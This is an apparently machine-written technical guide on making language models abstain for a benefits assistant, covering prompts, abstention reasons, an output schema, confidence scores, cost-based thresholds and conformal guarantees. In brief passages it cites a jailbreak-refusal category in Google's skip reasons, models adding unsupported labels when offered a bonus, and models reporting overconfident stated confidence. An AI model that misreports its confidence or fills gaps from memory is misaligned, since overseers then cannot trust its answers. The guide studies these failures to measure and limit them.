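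Medical annotators also reviewed a small sample and judged that a clinician would have held off on answering 38 of its 49 incomplete questions. The Qwen models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11, which gives a recall of 13% and a precision of 71%. With only seven abstentions, the precision is uncertain, but the recall is clearly low.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstention option makes most models more uncertain, and increases uncertainty far more than removing the clue does. Part of that increase comes from their measure, which counts how many options must be kept for the right one to be among them 90% of the time. Adding the abstention option makes the list one longer. For GPT-4o mini on MedQA, one version of this count rose from 5 to 6, an increase equal to the one option they had added.

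In 2024, Madhusudhan and colleagues built Abstain-QA and used it to test how a sentence or two of instruction affects abstention. It has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, one of which is "I don't know/None of the above". They made half of the questions unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a wrong one. They gave each model every question under three conditions: with no instruction to abstain, with a warning about the consequences of wrong answers, and with a much sterner warning.

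On MMLU exam questions, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 26% of the unanswerable questions without a warning, 39% with the mild warning and 44% with the stern one. Its accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, abstained on 19% of the unanswerable questions without a warning and 71% with the mild one, but its accuracy on the answerable questions dropped from 47% to 27%. The stern warning had less effect on Mistral, which abstained on 30% of the unanswerable questions and had 45% accuracy on the answerable ones. Madhusudhan and colleagues note that smaller models may have trouble with the more complex instruction.

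The wording of the fifth option complicates these results. "None of the above" means that the other four options are wrong, while "I don't know" means that the model can't tell. On an unanswerable question, a model that knew the missing answer and a model that had no idea would both choose the fifth option and get the same credit.

### "Say 'I don't know' if you're uncertain"

The most common instruction is to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Every question has an answer, so a perfect model would never need to abstain. The study compared the instruction with a plain prompt and with its own prompt, which asked the model to state its confidence as a number, announced a score for each outcome (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining)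 and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

| | Plain prompt | "I don't know" if uncertain | Three-part prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini: coverage | 97% | 29% | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini: selective error rate | 53% | 22% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: coverage | 100% | 70% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: selective error rate | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B: coverage | 96% | 0.2% | 45% |
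| Llama 3 8B: selective error rate | 68% | 12% | 52% |

Given the same short instruction, one model answered 70% of the questions and another answered 0.2%. To find out how many correct answers were lost to abstention, Zong and colleagues made each model guess on the questions where it had abstained. With the short instruction, GPT-5 mini had withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% with the three-part prompt.

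They then removed one part at a time for GPT-5 mini. Without the stated confidence, coverage fell from 56% to 25%. Coverage rose to 76% without the scores and to 68% without the principles, and in both cases more of the answers were wrong. All three parts seem to have an effect, although a simple cut-off on the model's stated confidence did slightly better for GPT-5 mini at the same coverage.

GPT-5 mini didn't respond to changes in scoring the way a calculation would suggest. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention +0.4, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. If a wrong answer scores −100 instead, that threshold rises to 99.4%, so the model should abstain on nearly everything. But when Zong and colleagues made that change, the share of questions GPT-5 mini abstained on, among those it would have got wrong, went from 48% to 47%.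 Raising the score for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. Abstaining then always scores higher than answering, yet the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

This fits with RiskEval, where models did not respond to penalties of up to 100 points. GPT-5 mini apparently reacts to a large number next to the word "abstain" rather than to what the scores imply. An operator would do better to write down the situations that call for UNKNOWN than to adjust a points system.

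### One label, several reasons

The benefits assistant abstains 230 times a day. If every abstention carries the same label, the agency can see how often the assistant abstains but not what to do about it. Some users need a follow-up question, some need the address of a different organisation, and some have found a gap in the guidance. The label therefore needs to include a reason, and each reason should lead to a different next step.

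| Reason | Use it when | Next step | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUT_OF_SCOPE | The question isn't about the agency's benefits. | Name the organisation responsible. | 30 |
| AMBIGUOUS_QUESTION | The user has left out a fact or used an unclear word, and the answer under the guidance depends on it. | Ask the user one question. | 60 |
| CONFLICTING_EVIDENCE | Two passages that are both in force give different answers, and neither takes priority. | Send it to the staff who maintain the guidance. | 15 |
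| NO_EVIDENCE | The question is clear, but no passage contains the answer or a rule that settles it. | Search again, then report a gap. | 105 |
| LOW_CONFIDENCE | The passages seem to settle the question, but the confidence score is below the threshold. | Pass it to a stronger model or a person. | 20 |

If several reasons apply, the model uses the first one in the table. Software adds LOW_CONFIDENCE afterwards by comparing a score with a threshold, so the model never has to choose it.

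Separate reasons may not make the basic decision more accurate. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents abstain when they should, using a judge model with separate guidelines for each type of situation. In a 200-item trial, telling the judge the type of situation changed only about 1.5% of its yes-or-no labels, though its explanations became more precise. The main benefit of separate reasons is that they send each case to the right place.

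Google has a list like this in a deployed product, a service that answers questions from search results. Google Cloud's *Class AnswerSkippedReason (0.18.0)* documents twelve values that the service can return when it skips an answer. It doesn't divide them into abstentions and refusals, but the definitions make it possible to sort most of them:

| Value | When Google skips the answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
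| `OUT_OF_DOMAIN_QUERY_IGNORED` | No highly relevant search results | Abstention |
| `NO_RELEVANT_CONTENT` | Nothing relevant in the retrieved results | Abstention |
| `LOW_GROUNDED_ANSWER` | The service couldn't produce a well-supported answer | Abstention |
| `NON_ANSWER_SEEKING_QUERY_IGNORED_V2` | The query has no clear intent | Abstention |
| `ADVERSARIAL_QUERY_IGNORED` | The query is adversarial | Refusal |
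| `JAIL_BREAKING_QUERY_IGNORED` | The query tries to override the service's instructions | Refusal |
| `POTENTIAL_POLICY_VIOLATION` | Possible violent, toxic or similar content | Refusal |
| `CUSTOMER_POLICY_VIOLATION` | The query breaks a policy set by Google's customer | Refusal |
| `NON_ANSWER_SEEKING_QUERY_IGNORED` | The query is small talk | Neither |
| `USER_DEFINED_CLASSIFICATION_QUERY_IGNORED` | The query falls into a class the customer defined | Depends on the class |
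| `UNHELPFUL_ANSWER` | The answer isn't helpful, for any of several reasons | Mixed |
| `ANSWER_SKIPPED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED` | Default value, no reason given | Unknown |

An abstention rate that counted every skipped answer would include jailbreak attempts and small talk. The names of the values can also mislead. By its definition, "out of domain" depends on the quality of the search results, so a gap in the documents could trigger it even when the question is on topic.

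`UNHELPFUL_ANSWER` is the catch-all. Google's examples of possible causes are an unanswerable query, an irrelevant answer and a badly formatted answer. An unanswerable query may call for new documents, an irrelevant answer for a better model or search, and a badly formatted answer for a bug fix. A service probably needs a catch-all, but if its share grows, someone should read a sample to see whether some of the cases share a new reason.

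### A schema for the benefits assistant

The assistant returns five fields for every question:

```json
{
  "passages": ["ID of each relevant passage"],
  "status": "ANSWERED, UNKNOWN or REFUSED",
  "reason": "one of the five reasons, or null",
  "missing": "what would settle the question, or null",
  "answer": "the reply to the user, or null"
}
```

The model writes the fields in order, so it has to list its passages before it chooses a status. Software can then reject any ANSWERED response without a passage and any UNKNOWN response without a reason. REFUSED is for refusals on policy grounds. For simplicity, the model refuses none of the 1,000 questions in the example.

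Borderline questions show whether the criteria are precise enough.

**"I'm studying part-time from September. Can I get housing support?"** The only relevant passage bars full-time students from claiming. This doesn't establish that part-time students can claim, because a separate rule may apply to them. The assistant should return UNKNOWN with NO_EVIDENCE.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, made the same choice in a test built on the video game Minecraft. Its unanswerable questions concern features added after the cut-off date of the documents the models could search. One type asks whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. The correct response is to abstain, because nothing available to the model establishes the answer, even though a guess based on the iron tools might well be right.

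**"My partner moved out last week. Do I still get the couple's rate?"** Under the guidance, the couple's rate ends if a separation is permanent and continues if it is temporary. The user hasn't said which it is, so the assistant should return this:

```json
{
  "passages": ["couples-07"],
  "status": "UNKNOWN",
  "reason": "AMBIGUOUS_QUESTION",
  "missing": "whether the separation is permanent",
  "answer": null
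}
```

If the rate ended in both cases, the missing fact wouldn't matter and the assistant should answer. Unless the criteria require the missing fact to affect the answer, a cautious model could label almost any question ambiguous, because people rarely give every detail of their circumstances.

A user asks how much the winter heating payment is. One retrieved passage gives £300 for last winter, and another gives £320 from 1 November this year. Only the second is in force, so the assistant should answer £320. If neither passage had a date, it should return UNKNOWN with CONFLICTING_EVIDENCE.

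### Testing the criteria on people

If the table of reasons were replaced with "return UNKNOWN if unsure", the model could plausibly give that label to all three questions, along with misspelled questions, greetings and anything that takes some arithmetic. Before any model uses the criteria, the agency can check whether they are too vague by having two members of staff apply them separately and comparing the results. Anthropic's guide sets a similar standard for test questions, on which two experts working independently should reach the same verdict.

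Suppose two caseworkers each label the same 200 questions using the vague instruction, with the passages in front of them. They then label another 200 using the full criteria. Each caseworker marks 46 questions UNKNOWN in each set.

| | "UNKNOWN if unsure" | Full criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Both marked UNKNOWN | 26 | 40 |
| Only one marked UNKNOWN | 40 | 12 |
| Both marked ANSWERED | 134 | 148 |
| Agreement | 80% | 94% |
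| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Agreement of 80% sounds respectable, but most questions are easy to answer and the caseworkers would often agree by luck. If each marked 23% of the questions UNKNOWN at random, they would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the vague instruction, kappa is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.44 when calculated from the unrounded inputs. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

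The two measures can differ a lot. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four judge models labelled 2,400 responses. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a response gave an answer, with a kappa of 0.998. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the answers were faithful, but the kappa was only 0.38 because chance alone would have produced 75% agreement. It is much harder to judge whether the sources support an answer than to see whether a reply gives one. Most of the criteria for UNKNOWN depend on the harder judgement, so an agency should expect to revise them a few times.

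If the caseworkers keep disagreeing over whether to use AMBIGUOUS_QUESTION or NO_EVIDENCE, the criteria need a borderline example of each. If they can't tell apart two reasons that lead to the same next step, the agency can merge them. The set should also contain plenty of questions the model should answer. Anthropic had to balance its web search tests in the same way, because a test made up only of questions that need a search rewards a model that always searches.

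### When the model fills the gap from memory

Criteria that people can apply consistently may still fail with a model, because its training data may include facts that aren't in the sources. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) had three current models read short texts about a person and label the person's occupation, age, country and gender. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to return "cannot_determine". Some texts used the names of 995 public figures, and others used ordinary or invented names.

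When the text contradicted the models' prior knowledge, for instance by describing a film star as a plumber in Winnipeg, all three models followed the text every time. But when the text left out the facts and mentioned only that a person had joined a community choir, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often for a famous name than for an invented one. The gap was 15 points for age and 7 for country.

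Almost all of these unsupported labels (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not have exposed them. Promising a bonus for every label other than "cannot_determine" raised the rate of unsupported labels by 12.4 points, and threatening to remove inaccurate annotators raised it by 8.7. Telling the model that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure reduced the rate to zero, as did replacing the names with a placeholder. Both fixes had side effects on the gender labels.

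A benefits assistant could also return ANSWERED when the passages omit the rate of a well-known payment, using a rate from its training data that is possibly out of date. The prompt should therefore explicitly rule out outside knowledge. To test whether that works, the agency can take questions the assistant answers correctly, remove the relevant passages and count how many are then labelled UNKNOWN.

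### Typed labels and abstentions in free text

If a system writes ordinary prose with no label, someone has to work out afterwards which replies were abstentions, usually with a judge model. Searching for telltale phrases takes less compute. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 102 entries, such as "impossible to determine", in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*. But they use it to detect uncertainty in a model's reasoning, which often contains expressions of doubt even when the model goes on to answer, so counting matches there would overcount abstentions.

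Judges tend to overcount abstentions too. In *AgentAbstain*, the judge's label differed from the human majority's on 4 of 200 responses, and all four were answers it had mislabelled as abstentions. That is about 3% of the responses that weren't abstentions. At the same rate, a judge would mislabel about 22 of the benefits assistant's 770 answers and report 252 abstentions a day instead of 230. The judge also had to be corrected during development because it initially missed partial abstentions, where an agent blocks one risky step but completes the rest.

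The judge's instructions can affect the measured abstention rate more than its accuracy does. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a reply counts as an answer only if it contains no caveats or doubts. If 100 of the assistant's 770 answers were hedged, that rule would raise the measured abstention rate from 23% to 33%, even though users received the same replies.

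Replies that deny the premise of a question are especially hard to classify. In an example from Thakur and colleagues, a model was asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, and replied that the item wasn't recognised in the game and would therefore provide 0 armour points. The item exists and provides 4. Their judge labels such replies "premise denial", separately from abstentions and attempted answers. The judge's labels matched the human majority on 96% of 70 replies, and most of the disagreements involved replies that abstained in one sentence and denied the premise in the next.

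Under these rules, turning on step-by-step thinking made 8 of 13 models significantly worse at abstaining when they had no documents to search. Thakur and colleagues' findings about thinking changed when they counted premise denials as abstentions instead, so two teams using different rules could run the same models on the same questions and disagree about whether thinking hurts.

A typed label avoids this interpretation, but it records only the status the model set. If the model sets the status to ANSWERED and then writes "I couldn't find this in the guidance" in the answer field, the abstention is not counted. The copper armour reply would also count as ANSWERED, which is reasonable, since the model gave the user a number. Answers from memory get the same label as answers from the passages.

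A system that relies on this label also accepts every UNKNOWN without checking whether it is correct. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two models matched merchants to records. The system accepted their result when they agreed with enough confidence and sent 367 other cases for review. Both models wrongly returned "no match" for 46 merchants that had a match. Because the models agreed, the system accepted all 46 errors, and a reviewer who read only the disputed cases would not have found them.

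The typed label is the better basis for the benefits desk's daily count, with a judge reading a sample of replies to catch any whose text doesn't match their status. Staff should review the replies where the judge and the label disagree, and some of the UNKNOWNs that nobody has questioned.

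## Confidence signals and the threshold for answering

The benefits assistant abstains 230 times a day, and in 20 of those cases software withholds a draft answer for LOW_CONFIDENCE. The agency has to choose where the confidence score comes from and how high to set the threshold.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer is a single option letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence score. For longer answers, a system can average the logarithms of the token probabilities. The model already calculates these probabilities, but many providers don't release them. The average also reflects uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may assign a high probability to £320 as the amount of a payment but split the probability of the opening words between "The payment" and "You'll get".

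Asking a model to state its confidence works with any model and takes a few more tokens or a short second call. It is the only simple option for many deployed models, but it is a weaker signal than token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two signals in four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. On one question set, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

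Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and asked whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities mostly predicted both about equally well. A filter based on stated confidence will therefore partly repeat the model's own decision, so it is not a fully independent check.

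A third signal is agreement among sampled answers. The system answers the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. This "semantic entropy" is 0 if ten answers all agree and about 1.03 if they split five, three and two. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with average token probability on factual questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When both methods withheld the same number of answers, 85% of those withheld by semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% of those withheld by token probability.

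Checking for agreement across ten samples means generating and comparing 10,000 answers a day for a system that receives 1,000 daily questions. The check also won't catch an error that appears in every sample. If the benefits assistant retrieves last year's rate, all ten answers may give it.

A check that takes less compute is to change the question slightly and see whether the answer changes. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as an option in a random position the second time. If the model's choice changed in any way, the system abstained. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four question sets, this cut wrong answers from 40% to 20% of all questions, but it also withheld right answers on about 9%. About two-thirds of the withheld answers were therefore wrong, compared with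 40% if the system had withheld answers at random.

The models rarely picked "I don't know". On one question set, Qwen3-4B switched 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another option. Adding an option also changes the position of some of the others, which can affect a model's choice, so reshuffling the options and asking again might work just as well. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not include that comparison. Their method gained nothing for Qwen3-4B on a set where it was already right about 85% of the time. The method also gives only a yes or a no, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. A system that writes free text has no list of options to extend, but it could rephrase the user's question and compare the two answers.

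An operator who can read the model's internal activations can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict whether an answer is right. A probe adds very little computation per question, but training it requires a set of graded answers. Operators who can access the model only through a provider's interface can't use this method.

### Ranking and calibration

A score can be badly calibrated and still do its job. Suppose a model answers ten questions with these confidences:

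| Confidence | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The average confidence is 94.5%, but only six of the ten answers are right, so the model is badly overconfident. It still ranks its answers well. The right answer has the higher score in 22 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the system withholds every answer with a confidence below 93%, seven answers remain and one is wrong, so the error rate drops from 40% to 14%.

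The poor calibration matters when someone picks the threshold without looking at such data. A rule to answer only above 80% confidence would let all ten answers through, even though it sounds careful.

Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. An operator can grade some answers and rescale the confidence scores to match how often the model was right. Improving the ranking requires a better signal because, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't improve the ranking.

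They also describe how well a perfect ranking would do. If a model is right on a share a of all questions and answers a share c of them, its best possible accuracy on the questions it answers is 100% when c is no larger than a, and a/c otherwise. In the table above, a is 60%. At 70% coverage the limit is 0.6/0.7, or 86%, which the model reaches with six right answers out of seven. At 50% coverage the limit is 100%, but the model reaches only 80% because of the error at 95% confidence. A weak model, questions with unpredictable answers, a small test sample or a change in the data can also cause part of such a shortfall, and a better confidence score won't fix those.

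### A threshold from costs

Suppose the agency assigns a loss of 10 to a wrong answer, including the harm to the user, a loss of 2 to passing the question to a member of staff, and no loss to a right answer. If the assistant's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 10(1 − p). That is less than 2 when p is above 80%, so the assistant should answer above 80% and pass the question on below it.

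In general, with a cost W for a wrong answer and R for a review, the assistant should answer when

p > 1 − R/W.

The threshold for answering is calculated like the break-even point in exam scoring, with losses in place of points. If wrongly telling someone they don't qualify counts as a loss of 40 units, the threshold for eligibility questions rises to 95%.

The assistant could also decline, which leaves the user without an answer but doesn't involve staff. Suppose declining always carries a penalty of 5 units, because the user has to look elsewhere, and a review always carries a penalty of 2. Review then has the lower penalty at every level of confidence, so the assistant should answer above a single confidence threshold and ask for a review below it. If the penalty for a review were 6, the assistant should decline instead of asking for one. As long as both penalties are constant, there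 is no reason to use three bands in which the assistant answers the confident cases, sends the middling ones for review and declines the rest.

A limit on staff time doesn't change this. The agency may have to decline some questions, but if costs are constant, it doesn't matter which of the unanswered questions the staff take.

A middle band makes sense if reviews become less useful as the model's confidence falls, for instance because reviewers may also do worse on the questions that are hardest for the model. Suppose reviewers are wrong half as often as the model on the same question. A review then costs 2 for staff time plus 10 × (1 − p)/2 for reviewers' mistakes.

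| Chance that the model is right | Answer | Review | Decline | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | Answer |
| 70% | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | Answer |
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | Review |
| 30% | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | Decline |

The bands meet at 60% and 40% confidence. The threshold for answering has dropped from 80% to 60% because fallible reviewers are worth consulting less often. If reviewers were equally likely to make a mistake on every question, their errors would only add a fixed amount to the cost of a review, and the middle band would disappear again. An agency that wants three bands should therefore check how accurate its reviewers are on low-confidence cases.

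### Leaving the decision to the model

The agency could write "answer only if you are more than 80% sure" into the prompt and let the model apply the threshold. But the models that Wang and colleagues tested barely reacted to penalties, so it is unclear whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain at all.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They first gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain, and recorded the calibrated probability of each chosen option as the model's confidence. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. In GPT-4o, confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. GPT-4o was equally likely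 to answer and to abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a direction to its activations, as Itai and colleagues did with their smaller model. They found the direction by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were close in probability. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence between abstaining and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

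The swing is large, but it is less clear what it means. The probability of abstaining was used both to construct the direction and to compute the confidence measure behind the 67%, so a direction that simply made the model less likely to choose the fifth option might produce similar figures.

A model that uses its confidence to decide when to abstain can still decide badly. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, up from 64% when it answered every question. Assuming it would otherwise have repeated its first answers, about 60% of the answers it withheld were right. The prompt probably contributed to these abstentions, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

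When Kumaran and colleagues put a percentage threshold in the prompt, the models abstained more as it rose, but their actual cutoffs did not match it. GPT-4o abstained half the time at an instructed threshold of 46%, even when its confidence in its answer was 80%. The same prompt hardly affected Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

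Developers can also train a model to abstain, but then the abstention rate is hard to change. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen reward for abstaining. With abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, a model should answer when it is more than 25%, 50% and 75% likely to be right, respectively. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model with each reward. The three copies of Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the TriviaQA questions. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards.

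TruthRL did have a lower selective error rate than a threshold on the original model at the same coverage. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate r at coverage c into parts:

r = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

r₀ is the error rate before any abstention, A is the net number of answers that training corrected divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of withheld answers that were wrong at first. In the ten-question example, r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.7, A is 0 and D is 1, because all three withheld answers were wrong. The formula gives 0.57 − 0.43, or 0.14.

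TruthRL's D averaged 84%, about the same as the 85% for semantic entropy. Its advantage came from A. The training improved the models' answers, but the models were no better than a good threshold at choosing which answers to withhold.

Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and added a probe with an adjustable threshold for answering. At matched coverage, the selective error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods. The lead over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points; on the other two models, the probe was 0.3 points worse. An operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. However, accuracy training weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, so anyone who updates a model should refit the probe.

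### Setting the threshold on held-out data

To choose a threshold, the agency needs graded examples that it hasn't used to build or tune the system. Suppose it runs the assistant on 1,000 past questions. The model writes UNKNOWN for 210 of them and drafts answers to the other 790, and staff grade every draft. The agency then tries several thresholds on the raw score, with a penalty of 10 units for each wrong answer and 2 for each question left unanswered.

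| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Selective error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790 | 98 | 12% | 1,400 |
| 0.70 (current) | 770 | 86 | 11% | 1,320 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 56 | 8% | 1,160 |
| 0.93 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 1,100 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 15 | 3% | 1,150 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective error rate against coverage. Researchers often compare methods by the area under this curve, and a smaller area is better. For a service, which operates at one point on the curve, the error rate at that point matters more than the area.

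The lowest-cost threshold in the table is a raw score of 0.93, while the cost rule gave a probability of 80%. These are consistent because the raw score overstates the probability that an answer is correct. Of the 100 answers with scores between 0.85 and 0.93, 26 are wrong, which is above the 20% limit. Of the 100 between 0.93 and 0.97, 15 are wrong. A raw score of about 0.93 therefore corresponds to a real probability of about 80%.

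The 80% also applies only to the least certain answer the assistant gives. The others are more reliable, so 95% of all answers above the threshold are right. If an agency wanted "80% accuracy" and lowered the threshold until a fifth of all answers were wrong, it would let through many answers that cost more than a review.

The current threshold of 0.70 would be about right if a wrong answer cost only twice as much as a review, since answers with scores near 0.70 are wrong about half the time. The agency keeps it for now because its staff can't take on another 170 questions a day. A better score would help more than a higher threshold. If the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the assistant could give all 692 of its right answers and no wrong ones. With the present score, giving 692 answers means more than 50 errors.

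### From a curve to a guarantee

The 5% error rate at a threshold of 0.93 is an estimate from 600 answers, and another 600 could give a different figure. Conformal prediction methods use held-out data to provide a statistical guarantee, whatever model produced the scores.

Conformal prediction suits the step in which the agency tags each question with one of twelve benefits. The agency takes 999 graded questions, records the probability the model gave to the correct benefit for each, and finds the 100th lowest of these probabilities. If that is 15%, the agency forms a set for each new question from every benefit with a probability of at least 15%. These sets will contain the correct benefit at least 90% of the time, on average over repeated draws of the data. If a set contains exactly one benefit, the system uses that benefit. Otherwise, it returns UNKNOWN.

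The 90% guarantee applies to all questions, not just those the system answers. If the system answers only when the set has one member, and this happens for 60% of questions, the misses (10% of all questions) could all fall in that group, and one answer in six would be wrong.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) controls the selective error rate, which is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong. The operator picks a target rate, such as 10%, and an allowed chance of exceeding it, such as 5%. For each candidate threshold, the method counts how many answers pass and how many of those are wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. It chooses the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping this limit below the target. The confidence score doesn't need to be calibrated,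 as long as it ranks answers usefully.

A simple version of the limit is

k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n),

where γ is the chance that the limit is too low. The agency tries five thresholds, so it divides the 5% among them and sets γ to 1%. At 0.93, with 30 wrong answers out of 600, the formula gives 5.0% + 6.2%, or 11.2%, which misses the 10% target. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a tighter limit of 7.5%, which meets it. At 0.85 the exact limit is 10.7%, so that threshold fails even though the observed error rate was 8%. No threshold in the table can certify a target of 5%, since even at 0.97 the limit is 5.3%. The agency would have to grade more answers or accept lower coverage.

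Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven models, with semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. They split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are average results for three of the models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, using the exact limit:

| Target error rate | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4% wrong, 66% answered | 4.1% wrong, 39% answered | 5.5% wrong, 4% answered |
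| 10% | 9.2% wrong, 87% answered | 9.0% wrong, 61% answered | 7.1% wrong, 13% answered |
| 15% | 14.1% wrong, 96% answered | 14.0% wrong, 77% answered | 13.5% wrong, 47% answered |
| Error rate with no abstention | 16.8% | 27.1% | 34.7% |

Under the same guarantee, Qwen2.5-14B answers most questions and Vicuna 13B hardly any. In 86 of the 100 splits, the method found no threshold for Vicuna that met the 5% target. In the other 14, the error rate on the test half averaged 5.5%, above the target. Those were probably splits in which the results on the calibration half were unusually good.

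The experiments also used a less strict procedure than the proof requires. In the proof, the operator fixes a list of thresholds in advance and divides the allowed chance of failure among them. The code instead tests every score in the calibration data as a threshold, allowing the full chance of failure each time, and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Error rates mostly stayed below the targets anyway, but an agency that needs the guarantee should follow the procedure in the proof.

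Either guarantee also applies only to the average across all questions, so the overall error rate could stay below 10% even if one in five answers about disability support were wrong. If mistakes matter more on one topic, the agency needs a separate graded set for that topic.

### When new questions differ from old ones

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means the graded questions and the future ones come from the same mix and go through the same system, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores. Without exchangeability, the calculation still produces a threshold, but the error rate is no longer guaranteed.

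Changing how a model is run can make conformal prediction unreliable, even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small models on one test. They varied only the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities flatter or sharper, and the quantization, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. They aimed for sets of candidate answers that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The sets did so 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same in calibration and use, but only 63.9% on average when the settings differed, and 50.8% in the worst case.

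Low temperatures caused most of the failures. They sharpen the model's probabilities, so a right answer ranked second or third can get a probability close to zero and fall below a cut-off that suited flatter probabilities. The size of the effect varied widely by model and dataset, and some mismatches made the sets contain the right answer more often than intended. As a safeguard, Doula and Mühlhäuser also describe calibrating under every setting that might be in use and keeping the most cautious cut-off, which leads to larger sets and therefore more abstentions.

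Changes in the questions do similar damage. *Conformal factuality* methods remove doubtful claims from an answer to guarantee that the rest meets an accuracy target. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), this guarantee often failed on all three datasets when the calibration data came from a different source and Llama 3.2 3B did the scoring. Some scoring methods that had seemed robust with Qwen3-4B did worse with Llama, so an operator can't assume that a robust method will stay robust with a new model.

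A threshold can also become too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) predicts upper limits on the cost of running AI agents, a different task that uses the same kind of calibration. When limits calibrated on short conversations were applied to long ones, they held 98.8% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so the system would have rejected work needlessly. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the cut-off as results come in, brought the figure back to 90.0%.

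That remedy depends on finding out whether each prediction was right. An agent's cost is known as soon as the agent finishes, but the benefits agency may not hear about a wrong answer for months, if at all. To adjust its threshold the same way, it would have to grade a fresh sample of drafts regularly, including some the assistant withheld. It should also recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the temperature, the prompt or the guidance.

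## Sending unanswered questions to retrieval or back to the user

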